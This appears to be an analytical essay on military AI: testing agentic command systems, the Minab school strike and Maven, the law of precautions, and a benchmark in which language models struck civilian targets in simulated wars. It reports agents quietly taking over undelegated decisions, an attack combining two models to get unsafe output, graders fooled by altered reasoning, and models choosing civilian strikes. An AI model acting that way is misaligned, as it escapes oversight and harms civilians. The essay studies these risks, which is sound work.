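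A fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded, unconscious soldier to hospital illustrates the proposal. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. Dust on the track slows the vehicle and adds 2–3%, so it carries on. When a fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, the vehicle tries to report but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour later, when the message gets through.

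That is sensible for an ambulance, since the detour took just over four minutes of an hour's journey, against a limit of three. But the vehicle gained freedom because it lost its link. This would be dangerous in an armed machine, because an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming it. An order to such a machine should state which limits it may exceed when the link fails and which it must always obey. For example, it could be allowed to take a longer route but not to choose from a wider range of targets.

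The proposal also relies heavily on an analogy with people. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He ruled out mutual trust and gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues accept his view on trust but change the other four to "yes", with qualifications, based partly on the story they wrote themselves. Elsewhere they admit that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so it is hard to see how anyone could verify that a machine shares the commander's understanding.

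Supporters of human control could also reply that a commander who can't keep a link to an armed machine should send something else, or give the machine a task so narrow that it needs no interpretation. That would give up some military advantage, but it seems the better rule for weapons until somebody can test whether a machine interprets a commander's intent correctly, while the case for delegating to ambulances and supply trucks is already much stronger.

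### What testers need to show

Richard and colleagues explain why such a test is difficult for agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may hand tasks to other programs. The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Department of War launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing.

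The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system being tested. These include the assumptions that testers know in advance what information the system will receive, that its behaviour stays the same until somebody updates it, and that parts which work separately will work together. All eight are less reliable for AI agents. For example, an agent that remembers last week's operation may act differently this week even though nobody has changed its code.

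An agent can also take over decisions that nobody gave it. For example, an agent that maintains the map of ships for a naval task group might choose which radar or aircraft to query next, which also determines what the commander won't see. When one officer relieves another, it might pass on its own inferences along with real observations without marking which is which. Another agent, working across several headquarters, may reorder their priorities as the situation changes. Its job is to do this in response to new intelligence, but the output would look exactly the same if it had misread the commander's intent.

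When officers accept nearly every recommendation, the system is in effect deciding, though their approval can hide this. Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record each rejection and the reason for it. Commanders could also write down before an exercise who may choose sources, reorder priorities and move units, then compare the list with what happens.

The researchers set out ten claims that testers would have to support. The table gives each in plain words, with one method they discuss.

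| What testers need to show | One way to test or support it |
|---|---|
| The system suits a stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from that setting |
| Testers can spot a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Examine every step and tool used |
| High-consequence actions obey written rules | Have a separate checker block violations |
| Testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeat one task many times from the same start |
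| Testers can find what caused a change | Rerun the task with one memory altered |
| Corrections reach everything an error has touched, in time | Trace what each record fed into |
| Results for single agents hold for the team | Run the same scenarios with different team structures |
| Testers can observe messages between agents | Garble messages and watch the effects |
| Testers can trace an error to its origin | Plant known faults at handovers |
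| Testers can detect unplanned team behaviour | Monitor coordination for gradual change |

Testing the whole team matters because components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. In one experiment the researchers cite, an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two AI models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Using one AI model to grade another is also risky. A different study found that changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same could raise the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

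Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can support narrow claims about such systems if the methods mature, but not a general claim that a system is safe to use in command. They want test results to expire, with a named owner for whatever remains uncertain. They rely on documents and a dozen interviews rather than trials of a fielded system, and classified programmes may be further along. They also leave out the assumption that matters most to a commander, that a person can supervise the system, because testing it requires experiments on people.

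### Can the staff decide without the tool?

A headquarters can run one such experiment itself. The umpires should take the AI software away without notice in the middle of a busy exercise, while the opposing team keeps moving. An exercise planned without AI from the start wouldn't show whether the staff could cope with an attack.

The staff could first ask where their own units are and how old that information is, which places they may not strike, and who can approve an urgent strike if the general is out of contact. If they print the no-strike list every six hours, their copy will never be more than six hours old. If they have never printed it, they should stop striking near any location they are unsure about until they can get a copy.

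The umpires would then give the staff decisions to make by real deadlines and judge whether each one was sound, came in time, reached the people who had to carry it out and served the commander's purpose. The staff will almost certainly do less without the software. Suppose they make 40 decisions in a shift with it and 12 without it. They may still pass if the 12 include the retreat across the river and the 28 they dropped could wait until morning. They fail if they spend the shift trying to restart the software, or if subordinate units stand still because nobody told them the purpose of the operation.

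Some runs should leave the software on and feed it false data, since an enemy may prefer deceiving it to disabling it. The staff then have to notice the problem before they can switch to a fallback. A commander could have them check ten of the software's identifications by eye every hour and return to paper if three or more are wrong. If the software is still 90% accurate, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 7% of hours. If decoys have cut its accuracy to 50%, the rule will catch the problem in about 95% of hours. An enemy who learned the rule could plant a few obvious decoys to make the staff abandon a good tool, so the staff should return to the software once they have found out what fooled it.

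## The Minab school strike

A headquarters can act on false data even when no enemy has deceived it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. American records still listed the site as military about ten years after a fence had separated it from the base.

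The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the American side comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. They agree that the intelligence was old, but AI's role is less certain.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), and staff in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less between the first call and the explosion, according to testimony collected by Airwars (2026). One teacher was in the yard with her preschoolers at around 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. She said a second followed within a minute. Iran's education ministry counted three missiles, but the Associated Press could not establish how many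 there were. It found damage to at least five buildings in the compound by analysing satellite images.

The death tolls also differ. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gave the figures from Iranian state media. Human Rights Watch (2026) cited figures that Iranian authorities had given The New York Times in March. Airwars includes the Minab prosecutor's count and made its own by identifying victims by name.

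| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | – |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated October | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor said 168 was the earlier figure for all the dead, so the total of 182 probably counts all 168 as children and then adds 14 adults. The two lowest counts are the best documented and nearly agree, though the prosecutor's includes a six-month-old foetus. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

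### A school in an old file

Satellite images show how the building changed. The fence went up between 2013 and 2016, according to the New York Times (2026). The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to a CNN report of 7 July relayed in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

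At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the discovery never spread widely enough among the intelligence and military staffs.

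The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

The intended target is less clear. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, had labelled the school building itself a military target. One person told the Washington Post (2026) that the building was listed as a factory and approved for a strike, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. CNN's sources said the target was the Guard facility next door.

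Al Jazeera (2026) concluded three days after the strike that the targeting was probably deliberate. Someone may well have aimed at the building on purpose, but this doesn't mean they knew it was a school. The American officials have an obvious interest in calling the strike a mistake, but the story of the 2019 note is more believable because it embarrasses their own side.

### Warnings set aside for "expediency"

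CNN's report of 7 July relied on three sources familiar with the decisions. Harici reports that both databases carried alerts that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, and that a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list. Commanders approved targets despite the alerts. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", saying the commanders did not want to hold up the target lists, according to Reed (2026) in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, declined to comment.

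Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish before the war began. They started with moving targets and anything that immediately threatened American forces, and left fixed sites until later. This was a sensible order for checking, since launchers move and naval bases do not. The Minab site was a low priority for checking but was still on the strike list for the first morning. If a base's check could wait because the base posed no immediate threat, the strike on it could usually have waited too.

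The Americans also largely set their own deadline, since they and the Israelis chose the date of the attack after months of planning. Checking the site against the December image during those months would not have delayed the attack.

### What Maven did and didn't do

Nobody has shown publicly what the Maven Smart System displayed about Minab. The most detailed claims come from a September Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of that investigation, reports that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file.

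The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role. Its text lists overreliance on AI as one of three causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also lists excessive trust in AI as one of several causes.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it isn't an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as designed.

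Palantir and the CENTCOM personnel could both be right if staff relied on a check that the software was not built to make. This would be an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test. It would also mean that some Maven users did not know the software's limits.

The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and reports that the Minab base probably came from a list the US military had compiled over decades. The accounts could both be true if "suggesting" a target meant picking it from that list, but neither shows that Claude picked the school or summarised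 its file.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures are old and measure how well the software recognises what is in an image. They do little to explain the Minab strike, where the main problem seems to have been that nobody making the decision looked at a recent image.

### The missing civilian-protection staff

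CNN and Bloomberg reported that cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one before the war. Across the Pentagon, such staff fell by about 90% to fewer than 20, and none of them reviewed the Minab site, according to Erfan. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. Hegseth says the United States takes every possible measure to avoid civilian casualties.

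It is too strong to call the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, as one former Pentagon official did. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, before the cuts, and Bryant himself said the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there. But the cuts did remove people who might have caught the mistake. If each target needed half an hour, ten specialists could have checked 1,000 in just over six working days, while one would have needed about 62.

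### The unpublished inquiries

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. For the Minab strike, the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official said that a separate investigation, begun in March, was meant to replace it, but one of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead at once.

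An officer from outside CENTCOM led that investigation and submitted findings in April. CENTCOM kept them, and the official said failures going back years needed more examination. While commanders were still striking Iran, only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. Other files could have contained the same kind of mistake, and the officers choosing new targets had little chance to learn from this one.

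Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, despite repeated demands from Congress. By then, bereaved families had turned to a court in Tehran, and PressTV's *‘They never came home’* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, covered the first hearing. According to Erfan, the UN has found that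 the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime.

### What would have prevented it

More time with the same old file would probably not have saved the school, though a brief look at the December image might have. The military had about seven years after the analyst's note, and the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target during that time, according to a US senator's letter to Hegseth (Kaine, 2026).

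Connecting the databases would have been the most direct remedy. A note that the building now looks like a school is much harder to ignore than an alert that its record is old, especially if hundreds of other records carry the same alert. The connection would also have added no delay on the day of the attack. But it only helps with sites where an analyst has already noticed a change.

A rule against strikes based on old intelligence would cover the other sites. US doctrine already includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders can choose whether to use it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone started it for the Iranian targets.

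The rule for rechecking targets should depend on the age of the evidence, not the date of the last review, because the school's file had passed several reviews. Suppose 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets rest on images more than a year old. At half an hour each, checking them against new images would take 150 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 19 analysts. If the analysts aren't available, the air force can strike the other 700 first. Striking the remaining 300 would take about a day at the campaign's later pace.

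Once the war has started, the Guard could use such a delay to move people and equipment out of a base. Strikes on some fixed targets, such as air defence radars, also can't be delayed. A commander could still override the block for these, but should have to give a written reason under his own name. Such a reason would have been hard to give for the Minab strike.

AI could do much of the checking. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian buildings, and software that compares old and new images finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 50 sites. Analysts would then have 59 sites to examine, which would take about 30 hours instead of the 500 needed for all 1,000. The software would still miss one site, so it can't replace the other safeguards. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want a similar automatic comparison with public services such as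 Google Maps. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### Would AI have caught the error, or did its pace hide it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He writes that software can take in far more information than people can, and that even a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

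He is probably right that a systematic check would have found it. But the changes he calls subtle in the satellite images included a painted sports field and a yard full of children, which a person would probably have seen too. Software's advantage here is that it can check every site on the list, including the ones nobody has time to look at.

His own account also explains why having AI available was not enough. Reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images of the site. A person working from an outdated file would have had little reason to ask, so the software best at spotting changes would have run only after a person suspected one. It would make more sense to run the comparison on every target and send the anomalies to people.

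The opposing argument is that the error went unnoticed because of AI's pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time, and that machines combine so much of the intelligence that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. But the file was wrong long before Maven existed, so AI did not create the mistake, and a slower staff using the same file could have bombed the same building.

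But a slower staff might also have had a shorter list. If that list had included only targets with updated records, the school would not have been on it. Maven reportedly made target lists faster to build, but updating the records behind them still took analysts' time, so unchecked sites could get through more easily. How much this mattered at Minab depends on facts the Pentagon has not released, such as how long anyone spent on the file and how many other first-day targets had equally old records.

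AI checking is worth having even if the pace was to blame for the Minab strike, provided commanders don't add so many strikes that they cancel out the benefit. In the example above, checking reduces the number of civilian buildings mistaken for military ones from ten to one per 1,000 targets. If a command then struck ten times as many targets, it would again make ten such mistakes.

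## What the law requires of a fast decision

Commanders reportedly approved targets in Iran despite alerts that the records were old, because they did not want to delay the strike lists. Whether the law allows this depends largely on the word "feasible" in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed, so it binds none of the three as a treaty. Much of it still binds them as customary law, the rules states follow because they consider themselves obliged to. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the definition of a military target and the duty to take precautions as customary law.

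### Whom and what an attacker may strike

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians (Article 51) and on civilian objects such as homes and schools (Article 52). A building counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that has become a school no longer qualifies, even if the attacker's records still list it as a barracks. If attackers doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, they must presume that it isn't.

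The United States long rejected that presumption. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon asserted that customary law contained no such rule, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), an essay on the West Point law blog Articles of War. It also warned that enemies might exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. The new wording, quoted in another Articles of War essay, requires commanders to presume protection "unless the information available at the time indicates" a military objective.

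The rule of proportionality covers civilians near a lawful target. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no ratio of harm to advantage. A strike expected to kill five civilians might be lawful if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, but unlawful if it is a parked fuel truck.

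Armed forces use estimates of civilian tolls mainly to decide who must approve a strike. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with an expected toll of 35 civilians could be referred to the secretary of defense. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, warns that commanders who rely too heavily on computed estimates may stop making the contextual judgement that proportionality requires.

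### The duties in order

The precautions in Article 57 begin with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this duty has legal force of its own, because military operations include troop movements and other activity before any attack. The more specific duties that follow apply to attacks, and the main ones bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes both the staff who build a target list and the general who signs it.

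Suppose again that a truck under some trees may be a rocket launcher. The planners must do everything feasible to verify that it is one. Quéguiner, a former legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that they don't need to be certain, but must get more information if they are in doubt. If time passes between the plan and the strike, they have to update what they know.

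Commanders also have to make sure the weapon is aimed at the right target. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building.

Once the planners have verified the launcher, they choose the weapon, timing and direction of attack that endanger civilians least, such as by waiting until the launcher leaves a village street. If destroying another launcher would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, they must choose that one. They then weigh the remaining harm and cancel the attack if that harm would be excessive. If the attack may affect civilians, the planners must warn them unless circumstances do not permit it, as when the launcher would drive off after a warning.

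Even after approval, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the truck carries drilling equipment, or that a school bus has stopped beside it and the harm would now be excessive.

For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a quicker analysis based on criteria set in advance, provided it leaves room for practical precautions. He cites reports that in Iraq in 2003, American estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets but not for urgent ones, because staffs lacked time to make the estimates precise.

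### What "feasible" means

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that the term covers what is feasible given "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time" (published in WIPO's treaty collection).

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, concludes that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, the need for extra staff, more danger to the attacker's troops and a greater chance that the target escapes. Most rules of war don't allow this kind of balancing. For example, a government can't justify a deliberate attack on a hospital by arguing that the military disadvantages of sparing it were too great.

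By this test, a second look at the truck is feasible while it is parked, but probably not once it seems about to fire on a town.

Military lawyers judge fast decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on one charge, the needless devastation of northern Norway. He had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, and the tribunal judged him on how the situation had looked when he gave the order.

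This standard protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but it covers information he could readily have obtained as well as what was on his screen. If a recent photograph shows a playground and an analyst could have opened it in a minute, it isn't enough for the commander to say that nobody showed it to him.

### When the attacker chose the pace

Article 57 doesn't address whether a shortage of time excuses less checking when the attacker created the shortage, and lawyers can argue it both ways.

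One answer is that time is one of the circumstances. When it announced the 2023 manual, the US Department of Defense affirmed that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. Speed can also bring a military advantage. An air force that attacks without warning may destroy missiles that the enemy would otherwise have moved or fired, and in Wolf's balancing, losing that chance weighs against waiting. The attacker also chooses when every offensive starts, so if self-imposed urgency never counted, an attacker could hardly use surprise at all.

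The other answer is that choosing the pace is part of planning the attack, so the duty to take precautions already applies to that choice. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that if a command speeds up strikes before it understands the civilian environment, it is questionable whether it took precautions at all. Quéguiner's reading of "constant care" supports them, since a commander usually sets the tempo of a campaign before planning any particular strike. Elsewhere, international law similarly bars a state from pleading necessity for breaking an obligation if it helped create the emergency. The comparison isn't exact, because "feasible" limits the duty itself rather than excusing a breach of it.

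The second answer seems better, as long as it is applied target by target. A commander who chooses the day of an attack may still have good reason to hit the enemy's air defence radars in the first hour, and can then rely on the shortage of time for those radars. But for a storehouse that will still be there next week, he should have to show what he would have lost by waiting for a new photograph. This rule still allows surprise, because he can strike the radars at once and leave the storehouse for later.

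According to Quéguiner, the law requires an army to use the most effective means reasonably available but not to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, so a poor army without satellites can comply. It is less clear what the rule means for a rich army that gets rid of the staff who do the checking. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Pete Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing the teams that studied the civilian environment. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey. If "means available" covers only the staff who remain, a government can lower its own legal duty by firing people, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

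Better technology should increase the precautions the law requires of a commander. Articles of War notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with ways of gathering and processing information, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that a tool that makes more precautions possible can raise the standard. They cite a Pentagon report that the centre developed a layer of civilian data for the Maven Smart System and an AI assistant, which cut the time needed to validate civilian information by 97% in an Army exercise. If each check had taken 30 minutes, checking 300 targets would now take four and a half hours of work instead of 150. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time doesn't prove the checks are accurate. But if they are, a commander with such a tool would find it much harder to argue that he had no time to check.

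### Precautions before a target reaches an officer

Decision software affects decisions made long before an officer approves a target, though most legal writing on it has concentrated on that officer. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes the software as shaping how forces plan attacks and anticipate harm well before they use force. Wolf therefore divides the process into stages and argues that attackers must do everything feasible to verify at each one. The table lists the stages, examples of what could go wrong, and what might help.

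| Stage | What can go wrong | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which groups or types of object are lawful targets | Lawyers misapply the law to a whole group | Review the legal reasoning |
| Choose how to sort individuals | The method makes more mistakes than an alternative | Compare the software's errors with human analysts' |
| Choose the signs to look for | Civilians show the same signs | Measure how often this happens |
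| Sort the individuals | The software malfunctions, or the officer misses its mistake | Repair the software and give the officer time and data |
| Identify and locate the target | Somebody else is carrying the target's phone | Require a second sign, such as a face |

Wolf uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate. The system reportedly gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The signs it used reportedly included frequently changing phone or address and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. They are proxies, like a soldier's uniform, but each is much less reliable.

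Somebody has to decide how high a score is enough to mark a person as a target. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people who show every sign are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every sign. Suppose there are 1,000 fighters. A rule that requires every sign finds 500 of them and wrongly marks about five civilians. If the army accepts a lower score, the list might include 800 fighters, but with only 90% accuracy it would also include about 89 civilians. The lower score would therefore add 300 fighters and about 84 civilians. A commander who hears only that the new list is 90% accurate will not know that about 22% of the people added are civilians.

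Locating people adds more errors. Software might be right about 90% of the people it marks as targets, and right 90% of the time when it reports that a marked person has come home. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, a real target will be at home in only 81% of strikes. Wolf notes that under established procedures soldiers usually have to make just one of these judgements, because they decide whether someone is a target when they meet him. Both judgements are needed when a system marks people from data and locates them later.

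Measuring the error rate is a precaution, since nobody can judge whether an improvement is worthwhile without knowing that rate. Halving the errors on a list of 1,000 names saves 100 people from being wrongly marked if 20% of the names are wrong, but only five if 1% are. Wolf doesn't assume that software makes more mistakes than people. If it makes fewer, an army might have to use it.

This approach is much better than asking only whether an officer had 20 seconds or two minutes. But neither Wolf nor the treaty specifies how much delay is justified to save a civilian life, so two honest commanders could agree on every error rate and still disagree about which precautions are feasible.

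### Should the software need a legal review?

Before states adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The rule plainly covers a missile, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that ranks targets, because the program doesn't destroy anything itself.

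According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*, these systems probably face less scrutiny and fewer obstacles than autonomous weapons, even though they can influence which targets a force selects. An essay in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, recommends that a main tool for managing military AI be legal review before the systems are used. According to the essay, the technology can also help a commander cover more sources of information in real time.

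Reviewing everything that influences whom an army attacks would be impractical, because that includes maps and spreadsheets, and lawyers can't examine every software update. It would be sensible to decide what to review by what the software does. A program that schedules tankers needs no legal review, but one that marks people as militants is a method of choosing whom to attack, and Wolf calls it a method of warfare. If its error rate is extremely high and officers don't correct the mistakes, he thinks its use may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

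Even if a program passes a review, its use might be lawful when analysts spend an hour on each name but unlawful when they spend 20 seconds. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want states to test the model together with its data, its users, the command structure and the pace of operations, and to prove before deployment that the whole arrangement can comply with the law.

### Language models choosing targets

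Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey point out that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover the law of war. Drinkall's benchmark shows what a law-of-war test could look like. He ran 90 simulations of an air war among six fictional countries. Each of three language models played all six countries in 30 simulations, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

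Each run lasted 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half the actions on the list were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
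|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The difference between LLaMA and Gemini is too large to be explained by chance, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini is not. The setting had little effect on the number of civilian strikes. The models also became more destructive as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on real attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

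A run allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of the possible total. The strikes were also concentrated in some of the runs. Gemini struck civilians in five of its 30 runs, about five times in each, and LLaMA averaged about the same number in the runs where it struck civilians. The models differed mainly in how many of their runs included civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those runs had. Testers who ran a model only a few times could easily miss the problem.

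Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison, and the expected death tolls came from only three past attacks for each type of target. The models were ordinary commercial versions playing countries, whereas a military system would probably be adapted for its job and would advise a staff. Their makers have since replaced them with much more capable versions, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

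The benchmark also does not test for the kind of error made at Minab. When a model chooses to strike a "refugee camp", the label already identifies the target as civilian. The school in Minab was listed as a military site, so a model that refused every target labelled as civilian could still have recommended striking it. A useful second test would be to plant such mistakes in the files and count how many the model finds.

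### The law applied to Minab

The naval base in Minab was a lawful target, but the school was not. Just Security's analysis concludes that the strike on the school, on its face, violated the principle of distinction, because a target must actually be a military objective. Under the more lenient American view, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful is enough. But that belief is reasonable only if the people who held it had checked properly, so the case depends mostly on the precautions they took.

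The proportionality test gave the children little protection because it relied on the same outdated file. A planner who believed that the building belonged to the base and was empty would have expected few or no civilian deaths, and the strike would have passed the test.

Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible" as a precaution. The target could not move, American forces could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed that the building had changed. The best defence is that staff had thousands of old records and couldn't know which one hid a school, so checking would have taken more work than a glance at one photograph. But even if self-imposed urgency is accepted as an excuse, it is hard to explain what the attackers would have lost by leaving this building for a few days.

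Just Security also asks whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles after the first hit. If the second missile arrived within a minute, as one teacher recalled, nobody could realistically have reassessed the target in that time. The duty to cancel would then depend on what the staff could see before the first missile landed, when parents were already on their way to the school.

A state can violate the law of war without any individual committing a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Just Security concludes that a mistake based on an old database falls well short of this if nobody in the chain of command knew that the building was a school. The United States is not a party to the statute.

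The later reports of bypassed alerts make an innocent mistake seem less likely, but knowing that a record is old is different from knowing that a building is a school. Bypassing the alerts looks more like recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it when trying attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, and Quéguiner cites a view that bombing on mere suspicion could be a war crime. The UN's reported finding that the Minab strike was probably a war crime is easier to defend if recklessness is enough.

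Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The bypassed alerts might help prosecutors if standing orders required officers to update a record before using it. The case would be harder if the alerts were only advice. The Pentagon hasn't published the rules that applied.

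### When every strike is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, argue that AI could make war far more destructive even if all these rules worked perfectly and attackers struck only lawful targets and never caused excessive harm.

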